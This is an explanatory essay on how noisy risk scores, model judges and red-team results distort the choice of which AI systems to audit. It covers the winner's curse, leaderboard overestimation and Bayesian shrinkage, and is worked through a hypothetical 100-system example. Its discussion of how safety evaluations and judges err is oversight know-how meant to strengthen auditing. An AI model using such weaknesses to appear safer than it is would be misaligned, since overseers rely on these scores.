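# Allocating Limited AI Audits and Red-Team Tests When Risk Scores Are Noisy

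## What is being rationed, and why are risk scores noisy?

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the company that runs it, against stated criteria. In a red-team test, people or programs act as adversaries and try to make a system misbehave. Both need skilled staff, computing time and, often, access to confidential material, so government institutes, independent auditors and developers' own safety teams can examine only some systems, or some kinds of harm, in depth. One way to choose is to screen everything with an automated test that needs few resources, then closely examine whatever scores worst. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, describes automated tests as useful in roughly this way, as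 a baseline or screen alongside periodic human review. But the test results are estimates, and any errors in them affect the choice of what to audit.

Suppose an auditor has N candidates, which may be models, categories of harm, or deployments of a single model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that teachers planning lessons and software developers use the same model in very different ways, so deployments can need separate attention. Candidate i has a true risk θᵢ, which the auditor wants to know, such as its real rate of harmful behaviour under stated conditions. The auditor sees only a risk score sᵢ. A deep audit of candidate i costs cᵢ, and the auditor must pick a set of candidates whose total cost is at most the budget B. If all audits cost the same and the budget covers k of them, the obvious rule is to audit the k candidates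 with the highest scores.

### What an audit or a red-team exercise can reveal

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists five reasons for conducting an AI audit: to test compliance with regulation, to certify a technology against a standard, to check a designer's claims, to monitor an organisation's internal practices and to uncover vulnerabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) has a narrower subject, outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable models. It defines verification as confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model, and evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a system or a company. A frontier AI audit combines the two and requires deep, secure access to information the company does not publish.

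An auditor's access largely determines what they can find out. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to a system and read the outputs. Cen and Alur regard this as the minimum for a meaningful audit, because the observed behaviour definitely belongs to the system. But the auditor can't tell what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. An auditor who can also read training and governance records and interview staff can investigate those questions, and can examine systems that a company uses internally and never releases. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to current best practice, and at the highest the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged the upper two levels not yet feasible. Costs rise with each level, and they expect some of the cost to remain however much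 is automated, so they think it is important to allocate audits efficiently.

Red-teaming has a separate history, which *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces from the Prussian army's war games in the early nineteenth century through Cold War simulations and computer security to AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes its present form as "adversarial probing of AI systems to identify vulnerabilities". A successful attack shows that a failure exists but gives little information about how often it occurs in ordinary use. An unsuccessful exercise is weaker evidence, since another team, more time or a different language might have produced a failure. Majumdar and colleagues also object that most AI red teams probe only the model, and so overlook failures that arise from interactions among the model, the surrounding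 software and its users.

### Sampling noise

The score can be written as true risk plus an error:

sᵢ = θᵢ + εᵢ

The simplest source of error is the luck of the draw. Suppose a tester sends a model 200 dangerous requests and gets 10 harmful answers. The score is 5%, but another 200 requests of the same kind might well have drawn 8 harmful answers, or 13. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The standard error is then the typical distance between the score and the rate across that whole population. For yes-or-no outcomes with an observed rate p and n questions, it is

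SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 10 harmful answers in 200 requests, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/200) = 0.0154, or about 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 2% to 8%. The formula is rough with only ten harmful answers, and an exact interval would be slightly higher. To halve the standard error, the tester needs four times as many requests.

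An error of this size matters when the auditor ranks systems. If two models each receive 200 requests and give 14 and 6 harmful answers, they score 7% and 3%, and the first looks more than twice as dangerous. But if both had a true rate of 5%, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in fifteen. Many gaps in published rankings are no more reliable. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for the statistics of model testing, includes a re-analysis of one public comparison of several models, in which a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

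The formula holds only if the requests are independent, and often they are not. Testers write several versions of one scenario, and a model that fails on one version tends to fail on the others. If the 200 requests were 20 scenarios in ten wordings each, and all ten wordings always led to the same result, the test would contain 20 independent observations and the standard error would be 4.9 points. Most real tests fall between this extreme and full independence. On one reading-comprehension test, Miller found that the standard error tripled once he allowed for clusters of related questions.

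Sending the same 200 requests again removes only part of the noise. Language models usually generate answers with some randomness, which repeated runs average out, but the score still depends on which requests the tester happened to write. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the American standards institute, distinguishes performance on a test's fixed set of questions from performance across all similar questions, which evaluators tend to confuse. Risk auditors nearly always want to know the second, because real users will not keep to the wording of the test.

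### Judges, prompts and effort

Automated tests often use another language model, known as a judge, to decide whether each answer was harmful. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. Three judges classified 141 pairs of a request and an answer as safe or unsafe. The requests came from a public safety benchmark and the answers from four models. Each judge classified every pair eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three randomness settings, for 50,760 classifications in all. Disagreement between judges over which particular answers were safe accounted for 44% of the total variance, while the wording of the instructions accounted for 4%.

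Most of the answers were plainly safe, and the judges split over the borderline cases, about 6% of the total. In a test for rare harms, cases like these make up most of the score. The 44% share rose to 87% when Messing fitted a different statistical model, suited to outcomes that are nearly all of one kind, so the order of the sources is more dependable than their exact sizes. His five wordings were close paraphrases written by a language model, and he treats the figure for wording as a lower bound.

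By contrast, changes to the prompts given to the tested model can have very large effects. Messing cites earlier work in which formatting choices alone changed accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points, and other work in which the computing infrastructure changed results by up to nine points even with the model's randomness set to zero. These figures come from tests of ability, not of harmful behaviour, but a risk score based on a single format is vulnerable to the same problem.

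Risk scores also vary with how hard testers try to draw a behaviour out, which evaluators call elicitation. A model may have an ability that it does not show under default settings, and a tester who tries only those settings will underestimate it. If one team tests its model for a month and another tests a rival model for an afternoon, the difference between the scores partly reflects the difference in effort. Tuning prompts on the same questions that produce the final score can lead testers to overestimate a model's ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Scores can also depend on which company hosts the model, because hosts sometimes serve nominally the same model with different capabilities.

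Using human graders does not remove the noise. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used the same written criteria to rate 360 AI-generated mental health responses. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the conventional minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where an auditor would most want reliable ratings.

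### Noise and systematic error

Some of these errors would average out over repeated measurement. That part is noise. The rest is systematic error, which repetition does not remove, and a fuller version of the equation gives it a term of its own:

sᵢ = θᵢ + bᵢ + εᵢ

where bᵢ is the systematic error for candidate i and εᵢ is now noise alone. Suppose a model's true rate of harmful answers is 5%, and that the judge catches every one of them but also flags 3% of the harmless answers. The expected score is then 5% plus 3% of the remaining 95%, or 7.85%. With 20,000 requests the standard error falls to about 0.2 points, and the auditor has a very precise estimate of the wrong number. The worry is realistic. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a comparison with 6,442 human-verified samples found that model judges of adversarial attacks did, on average, only slightly better than a coin toss, and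 that they substantially overstated how often the attacks succeeded.

Consistency is a poor guide to this kind of error. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a study of automated safety ratings, agreement across five runs of the same judge ranged from 0.92 to 0.98, depending on the judge, but agreement among four different judges was only 0.78. Rerunning one judge would have shown an auditor almost none of that difference.

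Adding raters helps when their disagreements are random. In another part of Messing's study, nine people judged whether responses about state institutions favoured one country over another. Individual agreement was only 0.38, but the reliability of the nine-person average was 0.85. The psychiatrists' differences, however, ran in consistent directions and reflected different clinical views of what a good response is. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* concludes that neither averaging nor a larger panel can resolve such differences.

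Whether an error counts as noise can also depend on what the tester varies. The effect of a particular wording recurs if every run uses it, but tends to average out if the tester draws a fresh wording for each run. Similarly, using several judges dilutes the peculiarities of each one but doesn't remove a bias they all share.

### The 100-system example

In a hypothetical case, an auditor has 100 AI systems to examine and the budget for ten deep audits, which all cost the same. The systems' true risks follow a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 10 on an arbitrary scale. Eighty systems have scores from a good test, with noise of standard deviation 5. The auditor only had time to give the other twenty a rough test, with noise of standard deviation 20. Both groups are equally risky on average. The noise is independent across systems, and there is no systematic error.

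Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in risk:

reliability = variance of true risk / (variance of true risk + variance of noise)

For the eighty systems this is 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8, and for the twenty it is 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2.

| | Good test | Rough test |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | 80 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of true risk | 10 | 10 |
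| Standard deviation of noise | 5 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 11.2 | 22.4 |
| Reliability | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The risk scores of the twenty systems vary twice as widely as those of the eighty, although their actual risks do not. This extra spread alone will put too many of the twenty at the top of the ranking.

A difference in sample size can produce a contrast this sharp even when both tests are run well. Suppose that true rates of harmful answers average 5% across a group of models, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A test of 200 independent requests then has a reliability of about 0.8, and a test of 13 requests has a reliability of about 0.2. To match the larger test, the auditor would have to repeat the smaller one sixteen times, independently, and average the results, which would reduce noise but not systematic error.

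A test's reliability depends on the group of systems being tested as well as on the test itself. If the true risks in the example had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 10, the same good test would have a reliability of only 9/(9 + 25), or about 0.26. So a test that separates very different systems well may be nearly useless for ranking systems with similar risks.

### What the audits are for

The same hundred risk scores can justify auditing different sets of ten systems, depending on the auditor's goal. An institute that wants to find as much harm as possible should try to choose the ten systems with the highest total true risk.

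An institute that mainly wants to avoid misses, meaning dangerous systems that go unaudited, has to decide what level of true risk counts as dangerous. If the threshold is 60, about 16 of the 100 systems exceed it, so ten audits would miss about six of them even if every score were perfect. Only about seven systems exceed a threshold of 65, and ten well-aimed audits could cover them all.

When an auditor must advise on whether to release a system, a deep audit helps only if its result could change the advice. It may therefore be better to give one of the ten places to a system near the borderline for release than to a higher-scoring system that the auditor would block on present evidence, whatever the audit was likely to add.

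## When does noise send audits to the wrong systems?

Suppose that an auditor's risk scores are right on average for every system. The scores of the systems the auditor picks will still be too high on average, because the highest scores are the ones most likely to contain a large upward error. This effect is called the winner's curse, and Capen, Clapp and Campbell described it in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (1971) for oil companies bidding for drilling rights. The company with the highest estimate of the oil usually makes the highest bid, so the winner has often overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that overestimation is also expected without rival bidders, when someone ranks options by noisy estimates and picks from the top, as an auditor does with risk scores.

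The curse leads to bad choices when some scores are much noisier than others, because the ranking is then wrong and part of the budget goes to systems that are less dangerous than the ones left out. When all the scores are equally noisy, the highest ones exaggerate the risk, but the systems they belong to are usually still the best ones to audit.

### Why the highest scores are too high

The proof is short. Assume that the noise in each system's score averages zero over repeated tests. The auditor picks the system with the highest score, which we can call A. The system with the highest true risk is Z, which may or may not be the same one. A's score is at least as high as Z's, because the auditor picked the highest. A's true risk is at most as high as Z's, because no system is riskier than Z. It follows that

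s_A − θ_A ≥ s_Z − θ_Z

The left side is the error in the chosen system's score, and the right side is the error in Z's. The true risks alone determine which system is Z, so the error in its score averages zero. The average error in the chosen system's score must therefore be zero or more, and it is above zero unless the auditor always picks the riskiest system. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a proof of this form for a single choice in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The proof extends to ten audits if we compare the total score and total true risk of the ten chosen systems with those of the ten riskiest.

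The argument assumes only that the scores have no systematic error. It doesn't require a bell curve, independent errors, or equally good tests. But it doesn't show how large the exaggeration will be.

### How large the exaggeration is

The worst case is when all the systems are equally risky, so the ranking is pure luck. Smith and Winkler calculated that, with bell-curve noise, the highest of three scores then exceeds the true risk by 0.85 standard deviations of the noise on average, and the highest of ten by 1.54. The same calculation gives about 2.5 for 100 systems. The exaggeration keeps growing, though more slowly, as systems are added, so an auditor who adds candidates without improving the test can trust the top score less.

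The problem is smaller when the systems' true risks are further apart. Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values were evenly spaced. When the spacing equalled one standard deviation of the noise, the option with the highest estimate was the best one 73% of the time, and its estimate was too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average. With twice the spacing, the figures were 92% and 0.21. The 0.54 and 0.21 come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) issued after a reader found an error in their simulation. The original article gave 0.22 and 0.05, which made the overestimate appear to shrink much faster than it does.

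If both the true risks and the noise follow bell curves, there is a simple formula. Take the gap between a system's score and the group average. On average, a share of that gap equal to the test's reliability reflects real risk, and the rest is error. So for any set of systems chosen by score,

average error = (1 − reliability) × (average score of the chosen systems − average score of the group)

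Suppose the auditor in the 100-system example could have given all 100 systems the good test, which has a reliability of 0.8. The ten highest scores would average 69.6, which is 19.6 points above the group average of 50. A fifth of that gap, or 3.9 points, would be error, so the ten systems' true risk would average 65.7. With 1,000 candidates for the same ten audits, the error would rise to 6.0 points. With 100 candidates but a noise standard deviation of 10 instead of 5, the error would more than triple to 12.4 points, because more noise pushes the top scores further above the average and also makes up a larger share of that gap.

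Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a version of this formula for language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions, tested them on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang then tested the final version on 600 questions that hadn't been used to choose it. When the small set contained 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on that set than on the 600. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These gaps include errors that built up as the model reused the same questions each round, which the formula for a single choice doesn't cover. A red team could similarly overstate an attack's success rate if it picked the attack that worked best on a handful of requests and reported the rate on those same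 requests.

### Evidence from leaderboards

Public leaderboards rank AI models by the share of a test's tasks each solves. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the winner's curse raises the top scores. Nobody knows the winner's true ability, so they treated the published results as the truth and re-ranked the models many times on random draws of the tasks.

One of the tests was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software engineering tasks. Xu and colleagues drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked all the models again on that draw. They recorded how far the winner's score on the draw exceeded the same model's score on the full 500 tasks. They averaged this excess over 5,000 draws, then scaled it down because a test of 500 tasks is less noisy than one of 268. They made the draws smaller than the original test because the standard method, which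 draws as many tasks as the test contains, can fail when models are tied or nearly tied.

The leaderboard had 173 entries in February 2026, with two tied for first place at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated that this score was 0.9 percentage points too high. The best score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than that 0.9-point error. Across 14 tests, the estimated exaggeration ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point in half of them. The two largest estimates came from tests with only 50 tasks.

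To check their correction, Xu and colleagues split each test in half at random, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. Averaged over the 14 tests, the winner's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points, and the correction reduced this to 0.73. In a simulation with known abilities, it reduced the error from 1.41 points to 0.21. The correction accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for variation from generating new answers or rerunning a judge. It can also overcorrect when the real differences between models are about as large as the noise.

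The order was even less certain than the scores. On SWE-bench Verified, the test could not clearly separate the ranks of the top 13 entries. If this had been a ranking by risk, an auditor who could audit only ten systems would have had to choose them from those 13. The errors at the bottom of a ranking run in the opposite direction, so the systems that look safest tend to be somewhat riskier than they look. All 14 tests measured ability or answer quality, so their figures should not be taken as estimates for tests of harmful behaviour, where the true rates and the number of requests may be very different.

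### When all the scores are equally noisy

When every system in the 100-system example gets the good test, the top ten scores are 3.9 points too high on average. A correction would move every score a fifth of the way back towards 50 without changing the order, so the ten systems with the highest scores also have the highest expected true risk. An auditor who wants to find as much risk as possible can't do better than auditing those ten with the same information.

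On average, the audits would still cover only 6.8 of the ten riskiest systems because the test is imperfect, and a cleverer way of ranking the same scores wouldn't help.

The harm in this case comes from treating the scores as accurate. An institute might tell a regulator that the ten systems have an average risk of about 70 when it is nearer 66. If the institute audited them again a year later with an accurate test, the average would be about four points lower even if the developers had changed nothing. Anyone comparing the two averages could easily credit the audits with the drop.

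The order of the risk scores is safe to follow only if the systems come from one group, so that before testing the auditor has no reason to think one riskier than another. The noise must also have the same distribution for every system, and the density of that distribution must have a concave logarithm. A bell curve meets this last condition, but distributions with very long tails do not.

### When some scores are noisier than others

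The original example has eighty systems on the good test and twenty on the rough one, so it does not meet the condition of equal noise. Suppose the auditor ranks all 100 systems by raw score and selects the top ten.

A system needs a score of about 66.7 to be audited. For the eighty systems, that cutoff is 1.5 standard deviations above average, and about 7% reach it. The scores of the other twenty vary twice as widely, so the cutoff is only 0.75 standard deviations above their average, and about 23% reach it. The twenty therefore receive about 4.6 of the ten audits. Since both groups are equally risky, the twenty contain on average only two of the ten riskiest systems.

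Among the systems selected for audit, the roughly tested ones have an average score of about 80 but an average true risk of only about 56. The well-tested ones have an average score of about 72 and an average true risk of about 67. The auditor will probably look first at the roughly tested systems because their scores are higher, even though they are much less dangerous on average.

| Information used to choose ten systems | Average score of the ten | Average true risk of the ten | Number of the ten riskiest systems audited |
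|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 67.5 | 67.5 | 10 |
| Good test on all 100 | 69.6 | 65.7 | 6.8 |
| Good test on 80, rough test on 20 | 75.3 | 62.1 | 5.3 |
| Rough test on all 100 | 89.2 | 57.8 | 2.9 |

These are averages for a large population in the same proportions, so results for any particular hundred systems would vary. In the mixed case, the chosen systems' scores are about 13 points too high. Their true risk is 5.4 points lower than that of the systems that would be chosen with perfect knowledge, and the audits miss nearly half of the ten riskiest systems.

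Part of that loss is avoidable. If the auditor ignored the twenty rough scores and took the ten highest of the other eighty, the average true risk of the chosen systems would rise from 62.1 to 64.7. The auditor would also reach about 6.1 of the ten riskiest systems instead of 5.3, despite missing the two or so in the rough group. The raw ranking therefore does worse than ignoring the rough scores, even though they contain some information. Shrinkage, which moves each score towards the average by an amount that depends on its reliability, uses that information without giving it too much weight.

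How far noise misdirects audits depends on how much noisier one test is than the other. If both were equally noisy, the ranking would be sound. As the rougher test gets noisier, its scores spread out more and become less informative, and the systems that received it take more of the top places. An auditor should be especially suspicious when the systems tested least fill the top of a list.

### When the auditor cannot tell which scores are noisy

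The auditor may not know which systems had the rough test, contrary to the assumption so far. Developers may report a rate of harmful answers without the number of requests tested, or a database may combine results from several laboratories without recording how much testing each one did. The auditor then has 100 scores and knows that about a fifth are unreliable, but not which ones.

*Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) showed that in such conditions the very highest performers can be less able, on average, than those just below them. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) explains why this happens in Denrell and Liu's model. In some settings success leads to more success, so early luck grows until it outweighs merit. Exceptional results tend to come from these settings, so a high enough result is evidence that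 luck played a large part.

The same thing happens in the 100-system example once the auditor loses track of which test each system had. A very high score is much more likely to come from the rough test than from the good one.

| Risk score | Chance that it came from the rough test | Expected true risk |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 14% | 57.1 |
| 70 | 29% | 62.5 |
| 75 | 45% | 63.3 |
| 80 | 65% | 62.3 |
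| 90 | 94% | 59.5 |
| 100 | over 99% | 60.1 |

Expected true risk rises with the score up to about 75 and then falls. At a score of 90, the auditor can be fairly sure that the score came from the rough test, so a system with that score is a worse candidate for an audit than one that scored 70. Expected risk rises again from a little above 90, but it doesn't get back to 63.3 until the score reaches about 116.

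With ten audits to allocate, this reversal does little harm by itself. Skipping systems with scores from about 85 to 102 and auditing some from just below the cutoff instead would typically change only one of the ten choices and raise the average true risk by about 0.1 points. Most of the loss in the mixed case comes from not knowing which scores are poor, and reordering the scores without that information can't recover it. The reversal matters more when the budget is very small. The systems with the ten highest scores have an average true risk of about 62, while those with the two highest average about 61. An auditor who responded to a budget cut by keeping only the highest scores would therefore find slightly less risk per audit.

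Stricter selection can therefore lower the quality of what it selects, even when every score has, as far as the auditor can tell, the same kind of noise. In this version of the example, that noise is usually small but occasionally very large. Lagziel and Lehrer's *A Bias of Screening* concerns noise distributions under which a stricter standard has this effect. The effect arises in the example because the noise has long tails, so very large errors are common enough to account for most of the extreme scores. With bell-curve noise, such errors are so rare that an extreme score is still good evidence of high risk.

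*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) found a similar pattern in simulations of competing firms. Half of the new firms had high skill and half had low skill, and each firm's performance was the sum of its skill and a random term. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth. When the random terms followed a bell curve, the share of skilled firms rose steadily. When the random terms came from a distribution with very long tails and stayed fixed for a firm's lifetime, the share of skilled firms rose at first and then fell back towards one half. Firms that had survived 100 rounds of selection were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20, because only enormous luck could keep a firm in the market for so long.

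The decline disappeared when each firm drew a new random term in every period, because a firm then had to pass many separate tests and could not get through all of them on one lucky draw. Retesting the top-ranked systems with new requests is therefore better for an auditor than applying ever stricter cutoffs to the same scores.

An auditor would have to check whether the risk scores from each AI test have long tails. A rate of harmful answers can't exceed 100%, which rules out the unlimited errors in the simulations. But a fault in an automated test, such as a judge that misreads one model's formatting and marks nearly all of its answers as harmful, could produce a few extreme scores unrelated to risk. Retesting wouldn't help if the same fault occurred on every run. In either case, reading a sample of the answers behind the most extreme scores is an easy precaution.

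### When rough scores are good enough

An auditor may not need precise scores for every system. In *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates*, Casacuberta and Hardt (2026) studied a closely related problem, in which a planner can offer a programme to only some groups, such as schools or hospitals, and wants to choose those that would benefit most. The usual approach is to estimate the benefit for every group accurately and then choose the groups with the highest estimates. They showed that a good choice often requires much less data than accurate estimates do.

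For audits, suppose that every score is within ρ of the system's true risk. The auditor can then put one system ahead of a riskier one only if their true risks differ by less than 2ρ, so the loss from each mistake is small and scales with ρ. Mistakes affect only the systems near the cutoff for an audit, and if true risks are spread fairly evenly, the number of such systems also scales with ρ. The total loss is the number of mistakes multiplied by the loss from each, so it scales with ρ². To keep the loss to a share ε of the best possible total, the auditor needs scores accurate only to about √ε.

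If the goal is to come within 1% of the best total, ε is 0.01 and √ε is 0.1. The data needed for an estimate grow with the inverse square of the permitted error, so permitting an error of √ε instead of ε reduces the observations needed per system from about 10,000 to about 100, ignoring constant factors. In general, the total number of observations for M groups falls from the order of M/ε² to the order of M/ε.

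Casacuberta and Hardt tested the idea on data from five randomised trials in education, economic development, employment and health care. They treated the estimates from each full trial as the truth, then drew smaller samples and used those to choose groups. In every trial they reached nearly the best total with even less data than their theory required. These trials studied social programmes, and the result has not yet been shown for AI audits.

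The 100-system example fits the theory when every system gets the good test. Although the noise is half as large as the real spread in risk, the ten chosen systems have 97% as much total true risk as the ten riskiest. That figure slightly overstates the test's benefit, because ten systems picked at random would already have 74%. The good test achieves 89% of the possible improvement over random choice, and the raw ranking of mixed scores achieves 69%.

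A selection can also reach a high total while missing many of the riskiest systems. The good test on all 100 systems reaches 97% of the possible total but finds only 6.8 of the ten riskiest, because those it misses are mostly close to the cutoff. Salo, Liesiö and de Reyck drew the same distinction in *Optimizer's Curse in Project Portfolio Selection*, which simulated the selection of 20 research projects from 100 proposals. More evaluations brought the value of the selected projects closer to the best possible, but "justice to the individual is difficult to guarantee". That may be tolerable in research funding, but the total is the wrong measure for an institute whose main concern is to avoid leaving a dangerous system unaudited.

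### When only a few systems are dangerous

Casacuberta and Hardt's result requires all audits to cost the same and true risks to lie on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor must also be able to estimate every system's risk to the same known accuracy. The mixed scores in the 100-system example do not meet this condition. Finally, true risks must be spread out enough that no short stretch of the scale contains many more systems than it would if they were spread evenly.

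This last condition fails when most systems are nearly harmless. Suppose that 95 of 100 models give harmful answers to 0.1% of dangerous requests and the other five do so 1% of the time. All 100 then fall in the lowest 1% of the scale. An error of half a percentage point, which would be trivial on the full scale, is larger than the typical risk and more than half the gap between a dangerous model and a safe one.

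The auditor also needs more accurate scores when the last system to get an audit is less risky. Casacuberta and Hardt first show that an auditor is guaranteed 90% of the best possible total if the error in each score is at most 5% of that last system's true risk. If the last system gives harmful answers half the time, the permitted error is 2.5 percentage points, and about 400 requests would bring the standard error down to that level. If it gives harmful answers 2% of the time, the permitted error is 0.1 points, which would take 19,600 requests by the same formula. The guarantee allows for the worst case, so many auditors could manage with fewer requests.

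A test of 200 requests per model does a poor job of separating the five dangerous models from the 95 safe ones. A dangerous model gives two harmful answers on average, but about 13% of the time it gives none. A safe model gives at least one about 18% of the time, so about 17 of the 95 will. An auditor who picks the ten highest-scoring models, breaking ties at random, will find about 3.4 of the five dangerous ones on average. With 2,000 requests per model, the auditor would find nearly all of them.

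Finding a few dangerous models does not always require large tests. If the five dangerous models gave harmful answers 30% of the time, 20 requests per model would almost always be enough. True risks would still be bunched together at the bottom of the scale, so the condition would still fail, but the gap between the two groups would be wide enough for a very rough test to separate them. The spread that Casacuberta and Hardt require is therefore sufficient for a good allocation but not necessary. The hard case for an auditor is when dangerous systems are few and also fail rarely. A system that rarely fails might still be dangerous if each failure were very serious.

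Casacuberta and Hardt suggest two responses when too many candidates lie near the cutoff. A planner can use the rough estimates to calculate whether the proposed choice is certain to be close to the best, and collect more data only if it isn't. Or the planner can change the budget slightly to move the cutoff to where there are fewer candidates. With 200 requests per model in the rare-failure case, about 17 models would be tied on exactly one harmful answer, and the ten audits would run out partway through them. The auditor could instead audit only the four or five models with two or more harmful answers, which would find about three of the five dangerous models. Auditing every model with at least one harmful answer would take about 22 audits and find about 4.3 of the five.

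## How does Bayesian shrinkage correct the scores?

Because shrinkage moves unreliable scores further towards the group average, an auditor can use it to rank well-tested and roughly tested systems in one list. If true risks and noise both follow bell curves, the formula is

corrected score = group mean + reliability × (score − group mean)

In the 100-system example, the mean score is 50, and the reliability is 0.8 for the good test and 0.2 for the rough one. Shrinkage therefore lowers a score of 80 to 74 if it came from the good test and to 56 if it came from the rough one.

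### Why the correction works

Suppose that, before any test, the auditor expects a system's true risk θ to follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance τ². Statisticians call this the prior distribution, or prior. The test then produces a score s with noise variance σ². Bayes' rule gives each possible value of θ a weight, which is its prior probability multiplied by the probability that a system with that risk would score s. For two bell curves, the weight is proportional to

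exp(−(θ − μ)²/2τ² − (s − θ)²/2σ²)

These weights form a new bell curve. Its mean lies where (θ − μ)/τ² equals (s − θ)/σ², and solving for θ gives

θ = μ + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (s − μ)

The fraction in brackets is the reliability, so this is the same formula as before. The new curve's variance is (1 − reliability) × τ². In the example, the standard deviation of the auditor's uncertainty about a system starts at 10 and falls to 4.5 after the good test, but only to 8.9 after the rough one.

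Smith and Winkler recommended this correction to remedy the winner's curse. The corrected score is a system's expected true risk given all the data. The auditor chooses systems using only those data, so knowing that a system ranked first adds no information the calculation left out. If the prior is right, the true risks of whichever systems the auditor picks will on average equal their corrected scores.

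That is an average over many systems drawn from the prior, and it can be badly wrong for an exceptional one. A system with a true risk of 80 would get an average corrected score of 74 after the good test and only 56 after the rough one. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compare corrections for randomised experiments in *Valuing Winners* and warn that shrinkage can underestimate an option that is far better than the rest. In a safety audit, the underestimated system could be the most dangerous one on the list.

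### Estimating the prior from the scores

Auditors seldom know μ and τ² in advance. Empirical Bayes estimates them from the scores, using the fact that noise adds a predictable amount to their spread:

1. Estimate the noise variance of each score, from the number of requests or from repeated tests.
2. Calculate the variance of all the scores and subtract the average noise variance. The remainder estimates the variance of true risk. If it is negative, use zero.
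3. Calculate each score's reliability from the estimated variance of true risk and the noise variance of that score.
4. Shrink each score towards the group mean.
5. Rank the systems again by corrected score.

In the example, the variance of all 100 scores averages 200. Subtracting the average noise variance of 100 leaves 100, the correct variance of true risk. For any particular set of 100 systems, the estimate is typically off by about 35 if every score counts equally, but by about 20 if the auditor uses only the eighty good scores, so well-tested systems should count for more in step 2.

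For rates of harmful answers, shrinkage amounts to adding imaginary requests to every test. Suppose again that models' true rates average 5%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If these rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1, the prior adds about 52 requests with 2.6 harmful answers. A model that gave 2 harmful answers to 13 requests has a raw rate of 15.4% and a corrected rate of (2 + 2.6)/(13 + 52), or 7.1%. For a model that gave 14 harmful answers to 200 requests, the correction lowers the rate from 7% to 6.6%. The first model still ranks higher, but the gap between them falls from about 8 percentage points to about half a point.

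The imaginary requests also keep an auditor from treating a score of 0% as perfectly reliable. If a model gives no harmful answers to 13 requests, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, so an auditor who followed the five steps literally would leave the score at 0%. With the imaginary requests, the corrected rate is 4%.

### What happens to the ten audits

Suppose the auditor in the 100-system example corrects all the scores and audits the top ten. A well-tested system now needs a raw score of about 63 to get an audit, and a roughly tested one needs about 102. The average true risk of the ten chosen systems rises from 62.1 to 64.8, and the audits cover 6.1 of the ten riskiest systems instead of 5.3. An auditor who ignored the rough scores would do almost as well, because the roughly tested group now gets only about 0.2 of the ten audits.

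This allocation is right for an auditor who wants to maximize the expected risk of the audited systems, because a rough test provides so little information that nearly all of the twenty corrected scores stay close to 50. But an institute that mainly wants to avoid missing high-risk systems has good reason to object, because the twenty systems contain about two of the ten riskiest, and the audits will find about 0.1 of those two.

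An auditor could instead rank systems by the chance that their true risk exceeds a danger level. Suppose a well-tested system has a raw score of 62.5, a roughly tested one has a raw score of 100, and both have a corrected score of 60. The chance that true risk exceeds 65 is about 13% for the first system and 29% for the second, because the auditor knows much less about the second. With a danger level of 55, the chances are 87% and 71%, so the first system ranks higher.

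| Ranking used to choose ten systems | Audits in the roughly tested group | Average true risk of the ten | Systems above 65 audited, out of 6.7 | Share of systems above 75 missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 4.6 | 62.1 | 4.2 | 7% |
| Corrected score | 0.2 | 64.8 | 4.6 | 18% |
| Chance of exceeding 65 | 1.2 | 64.5 | 4.7 | 13% |
| Chance of exceeding 75 | 5.2 | 61.4 | 4.0 | 7% |

With a danger level of 65, the new ranking moves one audit to the roughly tested group and only slightly increases the number of dangerous systems found. The effect is much larger at 75, a level that about six systems in a thousand exceed. More than half the audits then go to the roughly tested group, and the auditor misses 7% of these very dangerous systems instead of 18%.

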